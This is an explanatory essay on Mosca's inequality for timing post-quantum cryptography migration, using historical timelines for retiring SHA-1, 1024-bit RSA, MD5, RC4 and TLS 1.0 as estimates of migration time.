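# Comparing the time needed to adopt AI safety measures with the time until dangerous AI capabilities arrive

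## What does the cryptographers' rule compare?

Mosca's inequality is a rule of thumb for deciding when to start replacing an encryption method that still works but will one day fail. An organisation adds the time its data must stay secret to the time the replacement will take, and compares the sum with the time left until someone can break the old method. If the sum is larger, the organisation already has a problem, even though nobody can yet break the old method. Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo in Canada, proposed the rule in 2013 because of quantum computers, which are still under development and could break much of the encryption on the internet.

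Developers and regulators of artificial intelligence (AI) face a similar decision. For example, a safeguard against AI systems that can break into computer networks unaided takes time to design, test and install, and such systems may arrive before it is ready. How useful the cryptographers' rule is for this decision depends on what its three quantities measure.

### Encryption, signatures and hash functions

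Traditional ciphers use one secret key, which the sender and receiver must share safely beforehand. Public-key encryption avoids this by giving each user a public key, which anyone may see, and a matching private key. A sender scrambles a message with the receiver's public key, and only the receiver's private key can unscramble it. The best-known scheme, RSA, dates from 1977. Its security depends on the difficulty of factoring. CryptoWorks21's *The 4th ETSI/IQC Workshop on Quantum Safe Cryptography, Toronto* (2016) explains that multiplying two large numbers is easy, but recovering them from the product seems extremely hard. The figure in a name such as RSA-2048 is the length of that product in binary digits. In practice, two computers mostly use public-key methods to agree on a fresh secret key and then encrypt their conversation with a faster traditional cipher, so anyone who breaks the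 public-key step also gets the secret key.

Digital signatures use a key pair differently. The holder of the private key computes a signature on a document, and anyone with the public key can check who signed it and whether the text has changed since. Browsers check signatures to confirm that a website belongs to a bank, and phones check them before installing an update. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2024) describes how signing software uses a hash function to handle documents of any length. The hash function reduces a file to a short string of fixed size, and the software signs that string.

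What counts as a break depends on the tool. Encryption is broken when an attacker can recover messages without the private key, usually by calculating that key from the public one. The attacker can then also read messages copied years earlier. A signature scheme is broken when an attacker can produce signatures that pass the check, and from then on a fake bank website or a malicious software update can look genuine. With hash functions, the usual worry is a collision, meaning two different files with the same fingerprint. An attacker who can make collisions can get a signer to approve a harmless file, then attach the signature to a harmful file with the same fingerprint.

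In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a method by which a large quantum computer could factor numbers quickly. Such a computer could break the widely used public-key schemes, for signatures as well as encryption. Traditional ciphers and hash functions would suffer less, and longer keys typically deal with the danger, according to *PQC for Engineers* (2024), a draft guide from the IETF, which sets technical standards for the internet. Andrew Regenscheid of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), interviewed in NIST's *Quantum Computers May Put Internet Traffic at Risk*, calls current quantum computers "much too small and unstable to threaten cryptography". Replacements, known as post-quantum cryptography, are already available. These encryption and signature methods run on ordinary computers, and their designers expect them to withstand quantum ones. NIST issued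 its first three standards for them in August 2024, and most organisations still have to decide when to switch.

### The three times

Mosca stated the rule at a workshop that the European Telecommunications Standards Institute hosted in Sophia Antipolis, France, on 26 and 27 September 2013, where, according to CryptoWorks21's *Cryptography leaders guide the future to new information security standards* (2013), researchers and officials met to plan a quantum-safe infrastructure. He set it out again in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers* (2015), the version that later writers tend to cite. It has three quantities, all in years:

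- *x*, the shelf life: how long information must stay secret after someone encrypts it.
- *y*, the migration time: how long it takes, from the decision to replace the old method, until the change is complete where it matters.
- *z*, the threat arrival time, which Mosca calls the collapse time: how long it will be from now until someone can carry out the attack.

The rule is that there is already a problem if *x* + *y* > *z*. On a 2017 slide in *Update on the quantum threat and mitigation timelines and managing quantum risk*, Mosca calls this a "theorem", in quotation marks, and words the conclusion as "then worry".

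The rule adds *x* and *y* because the last data sent under the old method must stay secret for *x* years after it is sent. Suppose a hospital decides today to change its encryption and finishes *y* years from now. A record sent the old way on the final day before the change is complete must stay secret until *x* + *y* years from today. From year *z* onwards, anyone who has a copy and the means of attack can read it. If *x* + *y* is greater than *z*, an attacker can read the record for *x* + *y* − *z* years while it should still be secret.

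The argument assumes that an attacker has already copied the encrypted data and is keeping it until the encryption can be broken, a tactic cryptographers call "harvest now, decrypt later". Nothing the hospital does afterwards can protect the stolen copy, because re-encrypting its own files doesn't change that copy. In *On the Practical Feasibility of Harvest-Now, Decrypt-Later Attacks*, Blanco-Romero, Almenares Mendoza and colleagues (2026) modelled what it would cost a state to store intercepted traffic and found the expense trivial. The price of large archives has fallen by roughly 95 percent since 2010. Their model leaves out the cost of getting access to the traffic, by tapping a fibre cable or enlisting an internet provider, which they call a substantial hurdle. The inequality therefore applies only to data that someone has intercepted. A record that no one copied in transit stays safe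 however long its shelf life, but its owner will seldom be able to tell whether it was copied, because passive tapping leaves no trace.

The same reasoning gives two dates. Anything encrypted the old way after year *z* − *x* will still be sensitive when the attack arrives, so *z* − *x* is the deadline for finishing. *A Global Readiness and Sovereignty Capability Model for Post-Quantum Cryptography Migration* (2026) uses this form of the rule, setting the deadline for each item of data at the quantum computer's arrival minus the time the item must stay confidential. Subtracting the migration time as well gives the latest safe date for starting:

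slack = *z* − (*x* + *y*)

Slack is how long an organisation can wait to start before it violates the inequality. If slack is zero, the organisation must start today. If it is negative, the organisation should have started that many years ago. Some planners reverse the sign. *Quantum-Ready Secure WAN* (2026), which describes a method for ranking network services by urgency, uses a "timing margin" that is positive when work should already have started.

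When *x* alone exceeds *z*, the deadline for finishing the migration has passed before anyone decides to start, and even an instant migration would not protect records sent yesterday. Migrating is still worthwhile, because each year the hospital cuts from *y* leaves the attacker with one less year of records to collect and later decrypt.

### Exposed secrets and failing systems

An organisation can violate the inequality while all its systems keep working. The harm is then to the confidentiality of old data, and it may never be discovered. If *y* alone is greater than *z*, the attack arrives while the organisation still depends on the old method for its daily business. Mosca distinguished the two cases in his 2017 slides, writing that if *x* + *y* > *z* the organisation cannot deliver the *x* years of security it needs, and that if *y* > *z* its systems "collapse" in *z* years with no quick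 fix. In his 2023 keynote, *Quantum Computing for Business Executives*, he gave operators of critical infrastructure the target *y* < *z* and holders of confidential data the target *x* + *y* < *z*. Since *x* is never negative, anyone who meets the data target also meets the infrastructure target.

"Collapse" is probably too strong a word for the first day of year *z*. An early quantum computer would be scarce and costly to run, so its owner would have to choose targets. But migration would still be slow when it was urgently needed. An organisation that is short of time cannot simply shorten the migration time, *y*. Mosca warns that rushing a migration is expensive and disruptive and leads to faulty implementations.

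Some invented cases show how the rule's result depends on what the same cryptography is used for. In all of them, *z* is 15 years. The 26 experts who answered the survey in Mosca and Piani's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025* thought a code-breaking quantum computer likely (51 to 70 percent) within that time. The shelf lives are based on *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026), which treats health data as confidential for the patient's lifetime and card data as sensitive for about 5 to 10 years. For the slower migrations, *y* is 10 years, the low end of the 10 to 20 years that Moody and colleagues say it usually takes to fully integrate a new standard into information systems.

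| Case | *x* | *y* | *z* | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical record of a patient with 50 years to live | 50 | 10 | 15 | −45 |
| Payment-card data on a cloud service | 10 | 2 | 15 | 3 |
| Website signature, checked on connection | 0 | 10 | 15 | 5 |
| Signature key built into a machine with a 20-year life | 20 | 10 | 15 | −15 |

Whatever the hospital does tomorrow, it cannot keep a medical record intercepted today secret for the patient's remaining 50 years. The record will become readable in 15 years, when the patient has 35 years left to live. A record sent on the last day of the migration, ten years from now, will become readable five years after it is sent. The same patient will have 40 years left to live when that record is sent, so the 50 in the table refers to a patient who has 50 years left at the end of the migration. The same quantum computer is hardly a concern for the card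 data, provided the company starts migrating within three years.

A website's signature has no shelf life, because the browser checks it only during the connection and forging it a year later is useless. With *x* at zero, the rule becomes *y* > *z*, and here the migration finishes with five years to spare. In this case *y* runs until browsers refuse the old signatures, which may be long after the bank has adopted the new method, because a forger can fool any browser that still accepts the old ones even if the bank no longer uses them.

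Other signatures have to last. A manufacturer may build a public key into a pump or a railway controller so that the machine can check its own updates. If nobody can change that key later, the machine stays open to forged updates for as long as it runs. *Quantum-Ready Secure WAN* therefore gives signatures a separate lifetime, based on how long others must keep trusting an identity, signed file or built-in key. Here *x* measures how long something installed today will stay vulnerable with no way to fix it, rather than how long data must stay secret.

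### Where the numbers come from

Organisations usually know *x*, the time their data must stay secret, or can look it up in a law or a contract. The migration time is more of an estimate. *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* puts it at a few months to two years for card payments handled in the cloud. It bases its longest estimates on industrial and embedded equipment, which stays in service for 10 to 20 years or more. The replacement algorithm may be the same in both cases.

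In 2015, Mosca put the chance that someone would be able to break RSA-2048 at one in seven by 2026 and one in two by 2031, which correspond to *z* values of 11 and 16 years. For an organisation at that time with a shelf life of 5 years and a migration time of 8, the total of 13 years violates the inequality if *z* is 11 and satisfies it if *z* is 16. Choosing a value for *z* therefore involves choosing how much risk to accept. Versions of the rule that use probabilities throughout, such as the one in *GAUGE* (2026), reduce to Mosca's when the arrival date is certain.

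The first of Mosca's dates has now come. *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reported that code-breaking quantum computers were still a future technology at the start of December 2026, and that rumours of an AI model breaking RSA were false. This is only weak evidence against his estimate, which gave a six-in-seven chance of this outcome. The even-odds date has moved from 2031 to somewhere between 2035 and 2040, based on Mosca and Piani's survey, in which experts put the chance at 28 to 49 percent within ten years. Estimates have since moved earlier again, and the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda now plans to finish migrating by 2029 instead of 2035. He concludes, as the rule requires, that old-style key exchange is already unsafe for anything that must stay secret for more than three years.

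Using a single *z* also obscures differences among attackers. The risk assessment in Mosca's 2017 slides has planners list the threat actors and estimate when each will get access to the technology, so a foreign intelligence service and a criminal gang would have different values. Blanco-Romero and colleagues object that even this treats data as either vulnerable or not, when the amount of computation an attack requires also matters. Under some older internet protocols, breaking one key exposes every session a server ever held. Newer ones create a fresh key for each session, so the attacker has to run a separate quantum computation every time. The objection is fair for bulk traffic, but it is less reassuring for someone whose messages a government would consider worth that computation.

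Finally, Mosca defined *z* as the time until a large quantum computer or some other method breaks the tools in use. The second half of that definition attracted little notice for years. In November 2026, AI agents working with cryptographers lowered the cost of attacking 1024-bit RSA, while leaving 2048-bit keys secure (Kovacs, *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, 2026). On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the mathematical problems behind online encryption (ABC News, *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses*, 2026). Outsiders can follow the construction of a quantum computer from year to year, but a mathematical shortcut may come with much less warning. Mosca had raised this point in the 2023 keynote. He observed that modern breaks had generally either been impractical at first, which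 left time to react, or struck algorithms that were not widely used, and he attributed this to luck that might run out.

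## How long did institutions take to abandon SHA-1 and 1024-bit RSA?

Of the three times in Mosca's inequality, the migration time is the easiest to estimate from past experience. Browser makers, certificate sellers and governments have abandoned several cryptographic methods that once protected most of the web. Two of the best-documented cases are SHA-1, a hash function, and RSA with 1024-bit keys. Writers who cite these cases give very different durations, mostly because they measure between different events. Depending on the dates chosen, the SHA-1 migration took 28 years, 12 years or zero years.

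### Four dates for every case

A fair comparison needs the same dates each time:

- *First credible warning*: researchers publish an attack, or a cost estimate for one, that other specialists take seriously, even if nobody can yet afford to carry it out.
- *Replacement available*: a better method exists as a published standard or in ordinary software.
- *First public break*: someone carries out the attack and shows the result.
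- *End of use*: the old method stops working where it matters.

Almost no cryptographic method disappears entirely, so dating the end of its use requires a convention. For the web, a sensible choice is the year the major browsers stopped accepting the method.

Mosca's *y* begins on the day someone decides to migrate, and none of the four dates marks that day. Often there was no single day, because thousands of organisations decided separately. The dates still set limits on *y*. Nobody can start a migration without both a reason to leave and something to move to, so the longest possible *y* runs from the later of the first two dates to the end of use. The shortest defensible *y* starts instead at the first announcement by someone with the power to enforce it.

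### SHA-1 on the web

SHA-1 has been in use since 1995, when NIST included it in a federal standard. It gives each file a 160-bit fingerprint. An attacker who hashes files at random can expect two to match after about 2^80 attempts, the square root of the number of possible fingerprints, because each new file can match any earlier one. That was far more computation than anyone could do in 1995.

In August 2002, before the warning about SHA-1, NIST published its replacement, a family of hash functions called SHA-2. The best-known member, SHA-256, produces a 256-bit fingerprint. *An Assessment Framework for Application-Level Cryptographic Agility* (Rameshan and Messmer, 2026) points out that programs call SHA-1 and SHA-256 in the same way, and that only the length of the output differs. In principle, switching between them was about as easy as a cryptographic migration can be.

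In February 2005, Xiaoyun Wang, Yiqun Lisa Yin and Hongbo Yu announced a method for finding SHA-1 collisions in about 2^69 operations, about 2,000 times fewer than random search requires. That was still more computation than anyone could carry out at the time, but cryptographers expected the method to improve and computers to get cheaper. In 2006, NIST told US federal agencies to stop signing with SHA-1 as soon as practical and to use SHA-2 for signatures after 2010.

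Agencies did not meet that deadline. NIST deprecated SHA-1 in 2011, discouraging its use without yet forbidding it, and banned it for most signatures from the end of 2013, according to Vumetric's *NIST says you better dump weak SHA-1 ... by 2030* (2022). In August 2015 NIST again told agencies to stop using SHA-1 to generate signatures and time stamps. In December 2022 it set 31 December 2030 as the last date for every protective use of SHA-1, including some that collisions don't threaten, so this date is not simply a third extension of the first one.

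NIST's rules bind federal agencies and their suppliers, but the public web moved on a different schedule. In early 2014, just after the federal ban on new signatures took effect, the internet survey company Netcraft found SHA-1 signatures on more than nine in ten web certificates, including a new one for NIST's own website. Microsoft had announced in November 2013 that Windows would reject SHA-1 web certificates from January 2017. In September 2014 Google announced that Chrome would show increasingly severe warnings for them. A month later the CA/Browser Forum, where browser makers and certificate authorities agree on common rules, barred its members from issuing new SHA-1 certificates from January 2016. SecurityWeek dates the end of issuance to 1 January 2017, a year after the forum's ban took effect. Certificate authorities issued a few during that year, some under exceptions for payment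 companies.

The share of the web still using SHA-1 near the end of the transition depends on whether one counts connections or websites. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, found that SHA-1's share of encrypted connections fell from 3.5 percent in May 2016 to 0.8 percent that October. The security company Venafi counted websites and found about a third still using SHA-1 certificates in November 2016 and a fifth the following March. Both can be right, since busy sites account for most connections and had switched early. Venafi's figure is more relevant to the risk of an attacker impersonating a small company's mail server.

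Chrome stopped accepting SHA-1 certificates in late January 2017, four weeks before the first practical method of making collisions became public. Vumetric's *Goodbye SHA-1* (2022) recounts that researchers from Google and CWI Amsterdam, the Dutch national institute for mathematics and computer science, disclosed the method on 23 February. They published two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 fingerprint, after a computation equal to about 6,500 years on a single processor and another 110 years on a graphics processor. Despite twelve years of warning, Firefox did not finish its withdrawal until the next day, and Microsoft did not finish until May, eleven weeks after the disclosure.

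The 2017 collision was of limited use to a forger because both files had to begin in the same way. In January 2020 Gaëtan Leurent and Thomas Peyrin removed that restriction with a chosen-prefix collision, in which the attacker picks two different beginnings, such as two people's names in two identity documents, and computes endings that make the fingerprints match. They spent about 75,000 dollars on rented graphics processors to produce encryption keys for two different people, such that a signature on one key was also valid on the other. If this is the break that matters for certificates, browsers finished abandoning SHA-1 three years before it happened.

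Rameshan and Messmer say the change from SHA-1 to SHA-256 took about ten years from the announcement of deprecation to widespread adoption, but they give no source. The figure fits if they are counting from NIST's 2006 instruction. The web took six years from the formal deprecation in 2011, and about three and a half from Microsoft's announcement. That last period is probably the closest to Mosca's *y* for the browser makers, who could enforce their decision by breaking any site that ignored it. *y* was much longer for an agency that started planning in response to the 2005 warning.

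### Where SHA-1 remains

The migration is unfinished outside browsers. In December 2022, NIST's validation programme still listed 2,272 cryptographic modules that supported SHA-1, according to Vumetric. A module is the software or hardware that handles encryption and signing inside a larger product, and federal buyers may generally use only those that have passed NIST's tests. Vumetric's *NIST Retires SHA-1 Cryptographic Algorithm* (2022) quotes NIST computer scientist Chris Celi as saying that the government would not buy modules with SHA-1 after 2030 and that companies had eight years to submit new ones. Under the policy in NIST's *Hash Functions* (2022), any module that still offers SHA-1 as an approved function after that date goes on a historical list.

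Measured to the deadline at the end of 2030, the migration from SHA-1 will have taken 25 years from the warning, 28 from the release of the replacement and 13 from the first collision. NIST expects that people may still need SHA-1 after that to handle information protected before the deadline, for instance to check the signature on an old contract, and will keep the specification available for this purpose.

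Some remaining uses of SHA-1 are less worrying because the known collision attacks do not defeat them. For example, two computers that share a secret key can use SHA-1 to confirm that nobody has altered a message between them. SIDN's *NIST fully retires the SHA-1 hash function* lists this use among those NIST is now retiring, along with random number generation and password hashing. SIDN, which runs the Dutch internet domain, was itself concerned about DNSSEC, a system that adds signatures to the internet's address directory so that computers can check whether an address is genuine. Some DNSSEC signature methods rely on SHA-1, and SIDN advised domain owners to check whether they needed to switch. Git, the tool most programmers use to track versions of their code, has long identified each version by its SHA-1 fingerprint, and many existing code collections still depend on it.

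Old methods also persist in legal texts. In December 2020, eleven months after the chosen-prefix collision, the trade agreement between the United Kingdom and the European Union required SHA-1 and 1024-bit RSA for emails carrying DNA profiles between police forces. The passage, on page 921, lists Netscape Communicator 4.x, a program from the late 1990s, among "modern e-mail software packages". The cryptographer Bruce Schneier quotes it in *Entries Tagged "RSA"* (Schneier, 2026) and attributes it to unthinking copying from an older text.

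### 1024-bit RSA

The replacement for 1024-bit RSA was the same algorithm with a longer key. Common software could already handle 2048-bit keys in the 1990s, though each signature took several times as much computation.

The warning about 1024-bit RSA came in 2003, when Adi Shamir, one of RSA's three inventors, and Eran Tromer published a design for a factoring machine called TWIRL. They estimated that custom chips costing about 10 million dollars could complete the most computationally demanding step of factoring a 1024-bit number in less than a year. Nobody is publicly known to have built one, but a large government could have afforded it.

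Results with ordinary computers supported the same conclusion. In 2007 a team from Lausanne, Bonn and the Japanese company NTT factored a 307-digit number in eleven months, and Campus Technology's *Researchers Step Closer to Cracking RSA Encryption* (2007) reported that researchers saw 1024-bit RSA as the next hurdle. This somewhat overstated the danger to 1024-bit keys, which have about 308 digits, because the factored number had a special algebraic form that allowed a faster method, and RSA keys do not normally have it. The record for numbers without such a form was then 200 digits. In December 2009 another team factored RSA-768, a 768-bit number from a list of public challenges, after two years of work.

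NIST had planned since 2005 to retire 1024-bit keys at the end of 2010. In January 2011 it deprecated them for signatures but allowed their use until the end of 2013, and it gave SHA-1 the same extension. The CA/Browser Forum also set the end of 2013 as the limit for 1024-bit keys in web certificates.

Browsers still contained 1024-bit root certificates after that date. A root certificate holds the public key of a certificate authority, and a browser trusts any website certificate that leads back to a root on its built-in list. An attacker who factored a root's key could therefore impersonate any website, rather than just one. Even so, roots were among the last 1024-bit keys to be retired. Mozilla removed its 1024-bit roots in stages from September 2014 into 2015, twelve years after Shamir and Tromer's estimate.

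A smaller case from the 1990s was resolved faster. In March 1999 the Netscape browser shipped with two 512-bit root certificates from E-Certify, a Canadian company. Researchers factored a 512-bit challenge number later that year, and Netscape removed the roots about three years afterward, in 2002. McPherrin (2026), in *I've factored the RSA keys of a Certificate Authority…*, found the keys in an archive of old browsers and factored them on a desktop computer.

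Outside the browsers, 1024-bit keys lasted longer. The root of the domain name system (DNS), on which every DNSSEC signature depends, used a 1024-bit key for routine signing until October 2016, though operators replaced the key every three months, which left an attacker little time to exploit it. Email providers sign outgoing messages so that receivers can detect forged senders. The 2018 revision of the standard for these signatures recommends keys of at least 2048 bits but still permits 1024. It also requires receivers to accept the shorter keys, so email has not finished this migration if the measure is what receivers will accept.

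### Has anyone factored a 1024-bit key?

Nobody has publicly factored a properly generated 1024-bit key. The public record was 896 bits on 1 December 2026, according to *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks the question. It had risen quickly that autumn after standing still for six years. In 2020 a team had factored RSA-250, a number of 250 decimal digits (829 bits), using roughly 2,700 core-years of computing, according to Schneier's page. A core-year is the work one processor core does in a year.

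*New RSA number factored* (Cook, 2026) reports that on 3 September 2026 an engineer named Eric Lu announced the factors of RSA-260, which has 862 bits. Lu said almost nothing credible about the method, but anyone can check the answer with one division, as Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* explains. Emmanuel Thomé, who helped to factor RSA-250, told the magazine that RSA-260 should take about three times as much computation.

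Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis factored a larger challenge number with help from Anthropic's AI model Claude and published both primes in *RSA-896* (2026). Weis had used Claude to adapt existing factoring software to graphics processors (GPUs), according to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026). The run took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, which implies about 1,100 GPUs working at once. *Is RSA broken?* attributes the year's records to faster engineering, not new mathematics.

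TechSpot's *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key* (2026) gives an estimate of 500,000 to 1 million core-years to factor a single 1024-bit RSA key, or 185 to 370 times the work for RSA-250. Nadia Heninger, a cryptographer at the University of California San Diego, told the site that a large technology company or the US National Security Agency could probably factor one, for tens of millions of dollars per key.

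Weis's result suggests a lower price. The standard formula for the best general factoring method says that the work for a number *n* grows roughly as

exp(1.923 × (ln *n*)^(1/3) × (ln ln *n*)^(2/3))

*Is RSA broken?* uses this formula to calculate that a 2048-bit number is about 35 billion times harder to factor than RSA-896. By the same formula, a 1024-bit number is only about 30 times harder. Thirty times Weis's effort would be 900 GPU-years, or a month on 11,000 GPUs. The true effort could be several times greater because the formula ignores memory, which becomes a serious obstacle in the later stages of the computation. Any company that trains large AI models could still afford it.

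Particular keys have been broken more cheaply. In *Factoring 1024-bit RSA*, Heninger, Durumeric and colleagues (2012) reported factoring a 1024-bit number in an hour and a half with five dollars' worth of rented computing. They exploited a fault in the way some devices choose their secret primes. If two devices choose the same prime, anyone can find it by computing the greatest common divisor of the two public keys, which takes a fraction of a second. They spent the hour and a half comparing millions of keys with one another. In *Factoring "short-sleeve" RSA keys with polynomials*, Ryan (2026) recovered 603 private keys by exploiting faulty software that produced keys with regular runs of zeros. Longer keys do not fix bad random numbers, so neither result counts as a break of the 1024-bit length.

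A result from September 2026 is harder to classify. Heninger and colleagues forged signatures for a 1024-bit key without factoring it, using 1,380 core-years on a university's computers. Their attack needs a service that signs whatever it receives without inspecting it, as some privacy systems do by design. The attacker collects a very large number of these signatures and combines them arithmetically into a valid signature on a new message. Schneier objects to calling this a new attack, since the underlying research dates from 2007, and notes that it works only on signatures without padding. Padding is the fixed formatting that nearly all RSA software adds before signing, and it destroys the arithmetic relations the attack depends on. The team expected AI tools to reduce the computation such attacks need. Within six weeks, Kovacs reported that Google DeepMind's agents had reduced the computation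 needed for both the forgery and factoring.

The first public break of 1024-bit RSA came in 2026, but it applied to unpadded signatures and not to ordinary web certificates, which have yet to be publicly broken. Browser makers therefore finished phasing out 1024-bit keys at least eleven years before any public break, although an intelligence agency with 10 million dollars to spend may have secretly had the capability for much of that time.

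### MD5, RC4 and early TLS

MD5 is an older hash function that SHA-1 was meant to replace. In 1996 Hans Dobbertin found collisions in its central component and advised designers to move away from it. Wang and colleagues produced collisions for the whole function in August 2004. Certificate authorities kept signing with it, and in December 2008 a team used 200 PlayStation consoles to forge a certificate that every major browser would have trusted. In February 2014 Microsoft pushed an update to all Windows users that blocked most MD5 certificates. By then many sites had moved from MD5 to SHA-1, after the 2005 warning about SHA-1, so they had to migrate twice. RADIUS, a protocol many networks use to check logins, still relied on MD5 in 2024, when researchers demonstrated a practical attack on the protocol.

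Websites widely used the RC4 cipher because it was fast. Scott Fluhrer, Itsik Mantin and Adi Shamir described serious weaknesses in it in 2001, and other researchers soon used them to break the encryption of wireless networks. Web connections used RC4 differently, so they seemed safe. A newer cipher, AES, became available for the web in 2002. In 2013, Nadhem AlFardan and colleagues showed that an attacker could recover a password or login cookie that a browser had sent many millions of times under RC4. About half of encrypted web traffic then used RC4. Chrome and Firefox dropped it in January 2016, and Microsoft's browsers followed in August.

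TLS 1.0, a protocol for setting up encrypted web connections, dates from 1999. By 2002 cryptographers had noticed that an attacker could predict one of the values TLS 1.0 used to encrypt each message. Version 1.1 fixed this flaw in 2006. In 2011 Thai Duong and Juliano Rizzo built a working attack, BEAST, that used the flaw to steal login cookies. Browser makers soon found a way to block BEAST without dropping TLS 1.0, which Chrome, Firefox and Microsoft's Edge continued to support until the summer of 2020.

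The table gives dates for the public web, and intervals in years.

| Method | Warning | Replacement | Public break | End of use | Warning to end | Replacement to end | Break to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHA-1 | 2005 | 2002 | 2017 | 2017 | 12 | 15 | 0 |
| 1024-bit RSA | 2003 | 1990s | none for ordinary use | 2015 | 12 | 16 to 25 | ended first |
| MD5 | 1996 | 1995 | 2004 | 2014 | 18 | 19 | 10 |
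| RC4 | 2001 | 2002 | 2013 | 2016 | 15 | 14 | 3 |
| TLS 1.0 | 2002 | 2006 | 2011 | 2020 | 18 | 14 | 9 |
| **Median** | | | | | 15 | 15 | 3 |
| **Range** | | | | | 12 to 18 | 14 to 25 | before the break to 10 |

Institutions took a median of 14 years, with a range of 12 to 18, counting from the year in which both a warning and a replacement existed. This is the upper limit on *y*, and it falls within the 10 to 20 years that Moody and colleagues at NIST allow for fully integrating a new standard. The times in the last column are usually about three years, but they start at the break, so they leave out all the work institutions did, or could have done, before it.

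The last column gives the slack under Mosca's rule, with its sign reversed, for signatures with no shelf life. If an organisation had applied the rule in the year of the warning, *z* would have been the time to the public break and *y* the time to the end of use. The slack was −10 years for MD5, −9 for TLS 1.0, −3 for RC4, about zero for SHA-1, and 11 or more for 1024-bit RSA. The true slack for RC4 and TLS 1.0 was lower still, because both protected confidential messages, whose shelf life must also be subtracted.

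This analysis treats the public break as the arrival of the threat, but attackers can keep a break secret. In 2012 investigators found that the spyware Flame carried a Microsoft signature forged with an MD5 collision. The method was a variant that no academic had described. Public dates can therefore make *z* look longer than it was for a well-funded target.

### Which cases people remember

These five cases are a small, non-random sample. Cryptographers tell the story of MD5 because the migration away from it went badly. A method that everyone dropped before any attack prompts no conference talks and seldom appears in lists like this one. The typical migration may well be faster than the median in the table.

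Google researchers published an attack on SSL 3.0, the predecessor of TLS, in October 2014. Chrome and Firefox had both disabled the protocol by the end of January 2015, three or four months later. That was a very quick response to the attack, but TLS 1.0 had already been available as a replacement for almost sixteen years when the attack was published.

There is a similar disagreement about DES, the American government's standard cipher from 1977. Loebenberger, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *On the Formalization of Cryptographic Migration*, call the change from DES to AES a notable exception to the slow pattern and attribute this to the known danger of someone trying every key. Rameshan and Messmer say the change took many years. It took four years if counted from NIST's publication of AES in 2001 to its withdrawal of DES in 2005, but 28 years if counted from 1977, when Whitfield Diffie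 and Martin Hellman warned that a machine costing 20 million dollars could find any DES key in about a day. In 1998 a civil liberties group built such a machine for about 250,000 dollars, and it took under three days. Many users also went first to triple DES, which applies the old cipher three times, and NIST allowed that for new encryption until the end of 2023.

Other choices in the table make the migrations look faster than they were. A handful of companies control nearly all browsers and can update them within weeks, so measuring only until browsers refuse a method leaves out slower users, such as payment terminals and mail servers. The table also omits unfinished migrations. If NIST keeps to its 2030 date, the federal retirement of SHA-1 will have taken 25 years from warning to end, longer than any of the five cases in the table. RADIUS still used MD5 in 2024, 28 years after Dobbertin's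 warning about it.

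## Why were some migrations slow and others fast?

Browsers took 12 to 18 years to drop SHA-1, MD5 and the other methods that cryptographers had warned about. Post-quantum key exchange, which replaces the step where two computers agree on a secret key, spread much faster. At Cloudflare, whose servers sit between visitors and a large share of the world's websites, it grew from about 2 percent of visitors' traffic in 2024 to more than half in October 2025. The difference in speed depended mostly on how easily the replacement fitted into existing software and how many people had to act.

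### The stages of a migration

A migration has six stages: cryptographers find a replacement, a standards body settles its details, programmers build it into products, laboratories certify those products, operators roll them out, and everyone stops accepting the old method. An organisation's migration time, *y*, covers only the stages that remain when it decides to move. For a hospital that decides in 2026, *y* excludes the eight years NIST spent choosing and standardising the new methods, but the hospital may still have to wait for the makers of its scanners to adopt them.

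The table shows the web's post-quantum migration. Most of the dates come from Cloudflare's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025). Go, OpenSSL and BoringSSL are software that many other programs use for encryption.

| Stage | Key exchange | Signatures |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a replacement | NIST competition, 2016 to 2022 | Same competition |
| Agreeing a standard | August 2024, plus an identifier for TLS | August 2024, plus almost a year of debate about formats |
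| Building it into products | Go in August 2024, OpenSSL in April 2025 | BoringSSL in April 2026 |
| Certification | Mainly for government buyers | Also for certificate authorities' hardware |
| Rollout | Chrome default in March 2024, half of human traffic by October 2025 | None in scans of public websites up to June 2026 |
| Switching off the old method | Not begun on the web | Not begun on the web |

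Some of these stages can overlap. Google first tried post-quantum key exchange in Chrome in July 2016, the year NIST opened its competition. Cloudflare switched on a draft of the eventual winner in October 2022, and Google made it the default in desktop Chrome five months before the final standard came out. Both companies ran the new method alongside the old one, so an attacker would have had to break both methods. They also controlled their own software, so they could replace the draft later.

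Other stages cannot start until earlier ones finish. A certificate authority keeps its signing keys in tamper-resistant hardware, and it cannot issue post-quantum certificates until the hardware's manufacturer has added the new method and auditors have checked it. Physical equipment involves a longer sequence. El Kaafarani, in *How a coordination gap is slowing the shift to quantum-safe security*, describes chip makers, device makers, network suppliers and operators each waiting for the one before. He runs a company that sells post-quantum cryptography, so he has a commercial interest in urging them to move faster, but the order is hard to dispute. Switching off the old method comes last because anyone who refuses it loses contact with everyone who still depends on it.

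### What causes the delays

Systems that depend on one another may have to migrate together. Loebenberger and colleagues model this by drawing an arrow from one component to another whenever the first cannot migrate before the second. If arrows lead from one component to another and back, the two must migrate at the same time, and the whole set of such components is called a migration cluster. A simple example is two programs that can each use only one fixed encryption method. The arrows between clusters never form a loop, so some cluster can always migrate next. The longest chain of these arrows sets the minimum number of successive steps, and hiring more engineers doesn't shorten it.

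They then calculate that a large system of *n* components, clustered at random, would have about *n*/ln *n* clusters, each with about ln *n* members. A system of 10,000 components would have about 1,086 clusters of about nine components each. If at most 11 clusters can move at once, the migration takes about 100 successive steps, but that number comes from dividing the cluster count by an assumed limit. The theorem therefore establishes a trade-off between many steps and a few very demanding ones, and real systems are not random. The model's worked example is GitLab, a platform for storing and testing code. Its 19 components form eight clusters, and the longest chain has three steps.

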